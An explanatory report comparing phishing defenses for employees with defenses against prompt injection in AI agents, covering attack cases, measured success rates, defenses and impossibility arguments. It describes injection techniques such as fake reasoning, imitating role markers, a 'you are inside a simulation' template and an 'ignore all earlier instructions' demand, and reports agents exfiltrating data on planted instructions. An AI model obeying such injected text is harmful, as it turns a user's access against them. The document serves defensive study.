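# Do lessons from defending employees against phishing transfer to prompt injection?

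## Phishing and prompt injection, and how each is measured

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message, usually an email, to get the reader to click a link, reveal credentials, pay or install something. In prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in content that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, will process, such as an email or a web page. The aim is to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from users' own attempts to override a model's rules. It matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to read mail, browse or run code for a user, because an injection may make an agent send someone a file, not just give a bad answer.

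Phishing is a much older problem than prompt injection, a term that dates only from 2022. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues note twenty years of work on filtering malicious email and cite a 2023 IBM study that still ranked phishing as the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into unsafe acts. Employers have long defended staff against social engineering, which raises the question of how much of their experience applies to agents.

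### Two emails, five stages

*Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a real case that shows where a phishing email can fail. A financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malware called Dridex. The lure, which is the story used in a phishing message to get its reader to act, was an invoice that needed urgent attention.

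At the first stage, delivery, the company's mail filter stopped 1,750 of the emails, and 50 reached an inbox. At the second, reading, recipients saw a well-written message with good spelling that was relevant to some recipients' jobs. A warning banner would take effect at this stage. At the third, decision, recipients ignored or reported 36 of the emails and chose to click on the other 14. The click itself was the fourth stage, action, and it launched the malware. At the last stage, consequence, 13 of the launches failed because the devices had up-to-date software. One succeeded, but the company detected and blocked the malware's attempt to contact its operator and cleaned the device within a few hours.

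An injected email goes through the same stages, but with an agent in place of the employee. OpenAI describes an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. In the test, a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a process for new employees. One email looked like a colleague's routine follow-up, but part of it told the assistant to submit an employee's personal details to an outside address. The attack worked 50% of the time.

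A filter that recognizes injections could have stopped this email at delivery. At the reading stage, the agent adds the email's text to its input, and the developer can mark that text as coming from outside. At the decision stage, the model treats the planted request either as material to summarize or as a task to carry out. If it carries out the task, the action is a tool call that would send the data away, and software around the model can still intervene. OpenAI built a check for ChatGPT that looks for transfers of information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks them. The consequence depends on what the agent had access to.

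The user may not see a prompt injection attack happen. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) documents a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a single email make it leak internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attacker who had used it.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model can follow instructions in an email it was only supposed to summarize because it receives the email and its developer's instructions as part of the same input. The model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or several words, and produces its output by predicting one token after another. As *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) explains, the model keeps no internal state between interactions. It works from a context window of limited length,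 which holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the current request. When an agent opens an email, the email's tokens are added to the same window. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the result "a unified input".

Developers do put dividers into this sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the usual scheme, in which tags assign each stretch of text a role, such as the user's words or the output of a tool, and each role carries a certain authority. The model should treat tool output, which includes emails and web pages, as information and never as instructions. But the tags are part of the sequence too, and the model has to learn in training what they imply. A model first turns every token into a list of numbers,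 and Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that in a conventional model this list is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model must infer the difference from context.

In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by passing their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that language models have no such separation, since inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

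That judgment applies to current designs, which can change. Zverev and colleagues altered several small open models so that data tokens receive a clearly different list of numbers from instruction tokens. Although the models had no training on attacks, the average share of successful injections on one test fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. This is a real gain, but well short of what separate channels achieve for databases.

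### Four families of defense

Training is meant to change the decision that an employee or model makes when it meets an attack. Employers assign yearly security courses, and many also test their staff with harmless fake phishing emails, a practice called simulated phishing. An employee who fails the test immediately sees teaching material, which is known as embedded training. The counterpart for models is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that it learns to ignore the attacks. Developers find many of these attacks by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system by hand or by machine. Refusing everything suspicious is no solution, because the agent needs the genuine content around the planted instruction to finish its user's task, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *PIPETTE*.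 Employees have a similar problem, because answering emails and clicking links is part of their work, as the NCSC reminds employers.

Warnings give people information when they need it. An employee may see a banner on mail from outside the company, or a browser alert before a suspicious page opens. A developer can give a model a comparable cue by enclosing outside content in markers and telling the model to treat it as data. David C cites work at Microsoft in which such marking made injection harder. The software can also warn the agent's user by pausing before a risky step and asking for approval. The user then has to make the final decision about a step in a task that the agent was supposed to handle.

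A filter is a separate system that inspects content or actions and blocks or flags what looks malicious. A mail filter strict enough to stop every suspicious email will also block some legitimate ones. Employees can catch some of what filters miss by reporting it. In the Dridex case, 25 employee reports gave the company its first sign that the campaign had got past the filter. For agents, developers place a classifier between the model and the content it reads. An agent's logs can provide some of the warning that employee reports do. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, so failed tool calls may expose them early.

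Containment starts from the assumption that some deception will succeed, and it limits what a person or model can access and do even when deceived. If a login requires a second factor, a stolen password is not enough to get in, and an employee without administrator rights cannot easily install malware by accident. For agents, David C relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger should not control. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker whose refund system caps the payout, however persuasive the customer is.

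### Failure rate and attack success rate

The usual measure for phishing is the failure rate, the share of recipients who take the unsafe action. Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of a California hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing and counted a click on the link as a failure. The usual measure for prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts or test scenarios in which the model carries out the attacker's instruction. Each scenario in CAISI's tests pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, which the tester hides in data the agent will encounter while doing the legitimate task.

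A phishing failure rate of 10% and a prompt injection attack success rate of 10% do not describe equal danger, because they measure different stages of an attack. The failure rate counts clicks, and an attack can still fail in many ways after a click. In the Dridex case, 14 of the 50 delivered emails drew a click, a failure rate of 28%, but only one device was infected. The attack success rate counts the tests in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

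Neither number means much unless we know how difficult the attack was. In the hospital study, the failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, so an employer can change its failure rate greatly by choosing a different one. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes how to rate an email's difficulty by counting the cues that might give it away, such as spelling errors or a disguised sender address, and judging how well its premise fits the recipients' work. An email with few cues and a close fit is hard to detect.

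For models, the measured attack success rate depends heavily on whether the tester uses static or adaptive attacks. A static attack is written in advance and is the same for every target, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to the target's behavior or built with knowledge of its defense. When CAISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, compared with 81% for the strongest new attack that red-teamers developed for that model. The rate also depends on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported a rate of zero in a restricted coding environment and 17.8% for a single attempt in a graphical one, both without additional safeguards.

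The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which put the chance of a successful attack at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on the same model across 129 scenarios in a different test, of agents that browse the web. All three figures can be right because the success rate depends on the test and the number of attempts, so none of them is a general rate for the model.

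The remaining requirement is an undefended comparison group. If an employer trains its staff and clicks decline over the year, the later emails may have been easier to spot. Ho and colleagues therefore assigned employees to groups at random, and those in the control group who clicked saw a plain error page with no teaching material. The comparison is easier with a model because a tester can run the same kind of attack with and without the defense. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that 7.03% of single adaptive attacks in a coding environment succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. From the second figure alone, a reader could not tell how much of the protection came from the safeguards and how much from the model.

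A model that does nothing also gets a perfect score for resisting attacks. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the agent finishes the user's task, with and without an attack.

Results can be reported as absolute or relative changes, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 untrained employees click on a phishing email, compared with 163 of 1,000 trained ones. The failure rate is 18.0% without training and 16.3% with it, an absolute reduction of 1.7 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 9%. The relative figure makes the training sound much more worthwhile, but only the absolute figure gives the number of clicks avoided, which is 17 per 1,000 emails.

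### What "lasting" means

A defense for employees lasts if it still helps months later. Training may not last, most obviously because people forget it. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which people scored better on security quizzes right after a course but had lost the advantage four to five months later. In one study, they had lost it after a month.

If nobody changes a model's weights, it will resist a given attack about as often in December as it did in January. But attacks will have changed by then, so lasting resistance in a model means resistance to attacks that people invented after its training.

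Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might ignore an instruction on a web page. It may identify the text as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, however it is phrased. Or it may match the request to attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar attack can succeed. A model using either method would get the same score on a test of known attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defenses rely mainly on matching known patterns.

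A developer who changes a model's weights has to measure its resistance to prompt injection again. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.1 and found it the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Employees face new attacks too, so a fair test of their training needs to use unfamiliar lures and take place some months after the training.

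## Three views on whether the lessons transfer

People who build and study agents disagree about how well the comparison with employees holds. Some treat an agent that reads hostile email as a new kind of employee that needs the controls employees already have. Others think the likeness is superficial, because a model follows planted instructions for a reason that doesn't apply to people. A third group thinks the difference gives models an advantage, because developers can train them in ways that employers can't train people. The groups overlap. OpenAI, for example, argues for treating agents like employees but also expects models to become harder to deceive than people.

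### The customer service argument

OpenAI's case begins with how injections have changed. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any visiting agent, and models not trained on such attacks often obeyed. Models have since become less likely to follow bare orders, so attackers have added persuasion. For example, the planted email in the ChatGPT test told the assistant that it already had authorization. A phishing message works similarly when it presents a password request as routine business.

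OpenAI then compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie. A customer might claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm if none is given. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually manipulate the worker anyway, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. An agent that reads strangers' messages for its user is in the same position. OpenAI therefore advises developers to build the controls that a human worker would have in a similar situation.

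The argument has three premises. First, the most effective attacks persuade their target with content that is misleading in its context. Second, neither a worker nor an agent can recognize every such attempt, and OpenAI thinks input filters can't either. Third, limiting the damage one mistake can do lets businesses function with staff who can be fooled, and the same limits work on agents.

The last premise is the strongest, and it hardly depends on the others. A refund cap applies whether the refund was approved by a tired employee or by a model that had just read a string of nonsense characters. So OpenAI's practical advice would still be sound even if people and models fell for entirely different tricks. The similarity between people and models matters much more for other lessons from phishing. To predict from experience with employees how well training or warnings will work on a model,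 we would need some reason to think that both make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI offers no such reason beyond its experience of real attacks, and it does not claim that models should get the training that employees get. It does credit its own safety training with stopping most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of.

Sellers of security awareness training make the same comparison. "Prompt injection is phishing, but the target is the AI," writes Malik (2026) in *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk*. Malik works for KnowBe4, which sells simulated phishing and training to employers. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, because customers who believe it may look to their phishing supplier for protection against injections. The article ends with an advertisement for KnowBe4's agent security product. But Malik's advice has little to do with training. Malik thinks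 there is no known complete fix inside the model and recommends narrow permissions, human confirmation of consequential actions and detailed logs. OpenAI, which sells agents, also has an interest in the comparison, because it makes an agent that is occasionally deceived seem like a normal business risk, as a fallible worker is.

### The confused deputy argument

David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program into misusing its greater authority. Suppose a printing service can read every file on an office computer. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks only its own permissions. A programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions too, which works because each request arrives with a known sender.

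An agent that reads mail holds its user's authority, and a stranger's email may get it to use that authority for the stranger. The programmer cannot apply the same fix inside the model, because the model's decision carries no record of who asked for it. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, so part of the material to be judged becomes an instruction to the model.

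David C concludes that a language model is "inherently confusable", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which can be fixed. In his view, training, marking and detection all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, so they make attacks less likely without ruling them out. Blocking known phrases is less effective still, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and to drop the project if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

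Ye and colleagues tested for this confusion inside models by placing identical passages of web text inside different role tags. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell which tag surrounded the text. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They found that a text's style affects the same internal features as its tag, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. An injection that imitates a trusted role can therefore gain that role's authority inside the model, even though its tag is correct.

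David C worries that a bad analogy produces misplaced confidence. Developers who think prompt injection is another form of SQL injection will expect a single fix to end it. But even SQL injection took a long time to go away. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. By then SQL databases were a core part of many websites, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their software. His warning would also apply to a developer who thinks of an agent as a naive new employee and expects it to stop making mistakes with instruction and experience.

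### The drive-through argument

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask what protects a fast-food worker from a driver who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore all earlier instructions and hand over the cash. No worker would comply, but models have followed requests about as crude.

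Schneier and Raghavan attribute the worker's resistance to several layers of defense. People have general instincts about tone, motive and risk, which make them especially careful with anything irreversible. They learn whom to trust by dealing with the same people repeatedly. Their workplace also trains them in procedures, including whom to ask when a request falls outside the rules. A worker uses all of this to judge a request by what is happening, who is asking and what the job allows. Schneier and Raghavan also describe an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop and think again when something feels wrong.

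In their account, models lack most of this. A model reduces the different kinds of context to similarities between texts, and it does not build up trust or suspicion through repeated dealings with someone. If a user asks a chatbot whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money, it will answer no, but it cannot distinguish doing that job from discussing it. A worker in doubt would ask the manager, while a model tends to decide for itself because developers have trained it to give answers and to please. That training also concentrates on average cases rather than the unusual ones that security depends on.

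Schneier and Raghavan accept that people can be deceived. They describe a caller who posed as a police officer and, over long phone calls, persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Elaborate frauds work similarly, by slowly building a false context in which the final request seems reasonable. People are evidently good at resisting an abrupt, absurd demand but much worse at resisting a deception that builds slowly. This limits what the drive-through example can prove, because it involves the crudest sort of attack, while OpenAI's comparison concerns the attacks that replaced it.

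Some of the missing defenses that Schneier and Raghavan list don't come from how models read text. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the lack of an interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. Developers can work on all of these without a new architecture. For the drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan suggest training the agent narrowly on taking food orders and having it refer anything else to a person, which is close to what a restaurant manager would do with a new employee. They expect developers to achieve only two of speed, intelligence and security in an agent.

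They are more pessimistic about architecture in another essay. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who helped coin the term prompt injection, quotes their argument that every proposed repair gives attackers something new to exploit. For example, attackers write their own delimiters when developers use delimiters to mark outside text, and claim the highest rank for their instructions when the model ranks instructions.

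Willison objects to relying on the model to stop attacks because attackers will keep looking for the ones it misses. A 99% success rate would be excellent against random faults, but he calls it "a failing grade" in security. In March 2026 he was unconvinced by any protection that itself relies on AI, since its results vary from one run to the next, and preferred fixed limits on files and network connections. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns users most firmly against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, because the companies that sell models will not protect them.

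Willison (2026) has softened his view of training somewhat. After about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant in a public challenge and failed to extract its secret, he accepted that the developers' training seems to make injections much harder. He still advised against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might have got through.

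### The case for model training

An employer has to train people one at a time and start over with each new employee, while a developer who corrects a model's weights corrects every copy at once. The developer can also rehearse far more attacks than any workforce could, and a model does not get bored or tired. If these three advantages are real, we could infer little about models from disappointing results in training employees.

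When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it described a form of rehearsal for the model. During training, the company plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the planted text sounds authoritative or urgent, as phishing lures often do. A red team continually attacks the company's browser agent to find what the training missed. Anthropic said it aims to build agents that can handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", but that the problem is far from solved.

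A test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence that a correction can also help against attacks other than those that prompted it. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, which Anthropic then strengthened. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more information about the user's environment, so the result does not concern training the model's weights, but the one correction did reach every user of the product.

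Anthropic also tested for lapses of attention. It had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's actions during coding sessions, and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. The commands were not injections, though, so the study does not measure how hard the classifier is to deceive.

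OpenAI makes the most ambitious claim. It expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human worker, but adds that using such a model will not always be feasible or worth the cost. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

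Each of the three advantages has a drawback. Copies of a model share their remaining weaknesses as well as their corrections, so an attack that works on one user's agent will probably work on the next. Employees vary more, and in the Dridex case those who were not deceived alerted the company. Attackers can rehearse too, by buying access to the same model and practicing in private, and developers can rehearse only the attacks that somebody has thought of. At the time of the Opus 4.5 release, Anthropic said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks, so new training material depended partly on a scarce human skill. Steady attention does not help with an attack that the model consistently misreads.

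### Is prevention impossible?

In July 2026 Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, in which users try to override a model's rules themselves, and that other architectures might separate trusted from untrusted text. If Schneier is right, no amount of training will make a model safe. The informal argument from how models read text runs as follows:

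1. A model receives its instructions and outside content in one sequence, with no enforced boundary.
2. It must therefore learn from examples which text to obey.
3. Its examples are finite, and the possible ways of phrasing an attack are not.
4. So nothing guarantees that it will resist every attack.

This conclusion is weaker than "impossible in general" in two ways. A model without a guarantee might still resist every attack anyone constructs. The first premise also describes today's usual design and might not hold for a different architecture.

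*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) turns the informal argument into a theorem. The paper's security requirement is that two pieces of outside text with the same meaning must lead a model to the same control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool.

The proof begins with the limit on how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. With equal amounts of each, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible judge would be wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain for individual tokens, because the same words occur in both kinds of text. Pant and colleagues found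 that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens used in developers' instructions also occur in ordinary user messages. They assume some overlap remains deeper in the model, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text. Their measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, are consistent with this assumption, since the representations of the two kinds of text moved apart in the early layers and then partly converged.

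Next, the outside text has to influence the model's decisions, since a model that ignored it could not summarize an email. Finally, a developer can train a model on only a finite number of versions of a message, and correct behavior on those does not guarantee correct behavior on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defense inside such a model can guarantee that their requirement always holds.

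That much follows, but the proof then wrongly treats the lack of a guarantee as proof of an actual failure. When Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on two small models, both models refused every time, although the wording of their answers changed. Their requirement also differs from resistance to injection, because a completely insecure model could meet it by consistently obeying every planted instruction, however the attacker phrased it.

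*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-checked theorem about a narrower kind of defense, a wrapper that rewrites each input before the model reads it. The theorem shows that no wrapper can at once treat similar inputs similarly, leave safe inputs unchanged and make every result safe. Suppose each input has a danger score, and only inputs below some threshold count as safe. A gradual path from a safe input to a dangerous one then passes through an input exactly at the threshold. The wrapper leaves every input below the threshold unchanged, and because it may not make sudden jumps, it must also leave the one at the threshold unchanged, although that input does not count as safe. The theorem does not cover a filter that rejects suspicious email. Bhatt and colleagues state that it does not cover training or changes of architecture either, so it is no objection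 to the case for model training.

Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which is mainly about jailbreaks. Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of rules can establish every mathematical truth, and concludes that any finite set of guardrails can be evaded by some prompt, whatever the architecture. Vassilev's proof shows that for any checker there is some true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker cannot verify. That statement concerns the length of the shortest program that would print the prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack, although it would be useless in practice. The proof therefore does not show that the unverifiable statement leads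 to a successful attack.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it gives no reason to treat agents differently from employees. Vassilev says that the limits on AI systems resemble those on people, and no employer has ever had proof that its staff could not be deceived. NIST's summary of the work advises defenders to keep looking for weaknesses, fix them, plan for recovery, and try to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. A security manager could apply this advice to either employees or agents. By this standard, a small remaining success rate can be tolerable. Willison objects that one success may be enough to justify an attacker's search, especially when the agent can reach something valuable.

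The reply about other architectures has substance, because Pant and colleagues list designs to which their theorem does not apply. One has separate components for instructions and outside content, which exchange information only through a restricted interface. Another prevents outside text from influencing certain decisions inside the model. In a third, which developers can already build around an existing model, a separate policy program decides whether a tool may run. Pant and colleagues also count the design of Zverev and colleagues as an early example of real separation, though some injections still succeeded against it. Even when a reliable label shows where a token came from, the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in outside text.

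Separating instructions from data would also leave much deception untouched, because an agent has to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, an invoice with a false account number will misdirect the payment without containing any instruction. Willison gives a harder case, in which a malicious software package comes with setup steps that tell whoever installs it to run a second, harmful program. Following those steps is part of what the user asked for. An employee could fall for either trick. If developers managed the separation, they would remove the part of the problem unique to models, and the remaining fraud would resemble phishing more than prompt injection does now.

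The impossibility claim therefore holds only in a limited form. Training alone cannot guarantee that a model of the usual design will resist prompt injection, but it may still make successful attacks rare or hard to carry out. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable in their drive-through article, but there is better support for their later admission that "we honestly don't know" whether a model with a single channel could be immune.

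### Where the views part

All three camps recommend some containment. Even Anthropic, which now lets a classifier approve most of its programming agent's actions, advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. They disagree about how far anyone can rely on the agent's own judgment, and that depends on several questions of fact:

- Do the lures that deceive employees also deceive models? If OpenAI is right about the direction of attacks, the overlap should be large and growing. If David C is right about the cause, models should also obey text that would not deceive any person.
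- Does training help against attacks that appear after it ends? The case for model training requires that it does, and would be weak if models only matched familiar patterns.
- Do warnings and requests for approval keep working when people see them many times a day? For models, the matching question is whether marking outside text still helps once an attacker knows about the marking.
- Can filters and reports stop an attacker who revises a message until it gets through? Much depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before someone notices, and on whether one discovery protects everyone else.
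- How much access can a developer take away before the agent stops being useful? A refund cap costs a customer service department very little. Removing private data, outside content or outside communication from an agent that handles email may remove the reason for having it.

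## Whether people and models are deceived in the same way

An employee and an AI agent may act on the same deceptive email for different reasons, and each defense addresses a particular cause. Advice to slow down may help people who were hurrying, but it does not help a model that cannot tell whose text it is processing.

### Why employees click

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that employees at a Swiss company fell for phishing because they didn't know what it looked like. The company, which has about 60,000 employees, sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. The researchers then interviewed 25 of them, including 20 who had failed at least two of the tests. These repeat victims knew the usual warning signs, and the few who had read the training page said it contained nothing new. They blamed work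 pressure and the number of emails they had to process, and one described getting through an inbox by clicking "Next, next, next".

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lu and colleagues, which similarly found that multitasking and a heavy load on working memory make people much worse at detecting phishing, because the demands of the job keep them from thinking about security.

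The interviews are weaker evidence than they may seem. The 25 interviewees volunteered from about 200 people invited, and people are more comfortable blaming their workload than their judgment. Inattention also can't be the whole explanation, because people miss phishing emails even when they are looking for them. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants whose task was to sort emails into phishing and legitimate ones labeled 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate.

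The content of the lure also affects how often people fail. In the hospital study by Ho and colleagues, two simulated emails concerned staff benefits, and the failure rate was 7.6% for the one about open enrollment and 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. It seems likely that workload often determines whether someone checks an email at all, and that a good enough lure fools even people who check.

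### What works on models

Hurry cannot explain why a model follows a planted instruction, because the model processes every word of an email however many other emails are waiting. Two things might explain why the email in OpenAI's example worked in 50% of tests. It looked like office correspondence, with a reference to an earlier meeting and a list of mostly ordinary chores. The user had also asked the assistant to check every source that might be relevant, so a request to look something up fitted the task. This might have fooled an employee too, but the email also addressed the reader's AI assistant directly, which a person would probably have found odd. One example isn't enough to tell which feature made the attack succeed.

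A public competition provides much more evidence about technique. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built with 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

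The researchers used models to sort the attempts into 27 techniques. The most successful, at 4.3%, was fake reasoning, planted text that imitates the model's own train of thought. Telling the model to suppress its doubts was second, at 4.1%, and offering rewards or threatening punishment was third, at 4.0%. The last two have obvious counterparts in fraud against people, but fake reasoning does not, because people don't mistake a sentence in a stranger's email for their own thought. The ranking means little, because the differences are tiny and participants chose which techniques to try.

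A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers replayed successful attacks against all the models. The most successful techniques, which each worked around 30% of the time, imitated parts of the model's input: a tool command, the markers that separate those parts, or earlier messages in the conversation. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can outweigh the tag that shows its source. In the most widely successful template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and that the planted text controlled it. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An employee would probably delete such a message as nonsense.

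David C's account therefore passes one of its tests, since models do obey text that would deceive almost nobody. The success rates should be interpreted with care, because attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their injection, which real attackers seldom can, and the organizers asked for extra filters to be off. The models also date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

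### The same tricks on people and models

Ordinary persuasion can still work on models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tried principles of persuasion known from human psychology on three models that reason before answering. Across 126,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance with requests for help making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. These requests came from the user, so the experiment tested persuasion in general, not prompt injection. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, put persuasion into injections on copies of real websites. The injections diverted agents in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

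*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) is the closest test of whether phishing itself works on agents. The agents acted as inbox assistants, deciding what to do with each email. The researchers excluded fake system messages and commands to ignore earlier instructions, so the attacks relied only on social engineering. Six agents first received phishing emails from old public collections. They detected every one and complied with none.

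The researchers then had one model write new phishing emails, while another repeatedly revised the guidelines for writing them based on how each agent responded. Four of the six agents became much easier to deceive, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. The agents' scores on old phishing emails had not shown this difference.

Tan and colleagues also examined which kinds of persuasion correlated with failure in 180 of these tests. Agents were more likely to miss emails that presented a request as the next step in work already under way, and less likely to miss emails that relied on authority or urgency. The correlations were weak (0.24 for continuing work, −0.15 for authority and −0.20 for urgency), but a small follow-up experiment supported them. When the researchers replaced the appeal to continuing work with appeals to authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate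 rose from 25% to 100%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 67% to 100%.

According to Lain and colleagues, urgency is one of the tactics phishers use most against people, and the attention explanation suggests why it works. Agents may recognize urgency so well because so much writing about phishing warns against it. Disguising an attack as routine business seems more promising against agents, and it also works on people, as with the invoice in the Dridex case. OpenAI's example used the same disguise. Some lures therefore deceive both people and models, but an employer's list of the most dangerous phishing emails would be a poor guide to what will deceive an agent.

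A longer deception can distinguish social engineering from injection. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 320 tasks based on documented fraud cases, with a model playing the fraudster in conversation with an agent that could spend a user's money. In one pattern, the fraudster asked for a trivial payment and then for larger ones, and the agents judged each request without considering the running total. Across 11 models on the Chinese tasks, agents verified only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. The attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

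The researchers then repeated the conversations with injected commands added to the fraudster's messages. The attack success rate against GPT-6 rose from 16.9% to 42.5%, while the rate against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injections made it more cautious. The same four models were the easiest to deceive under both conditions, so He, Han and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are independent abilities. But among the stronger models, a good score on one did not guarantee a good score on the other.

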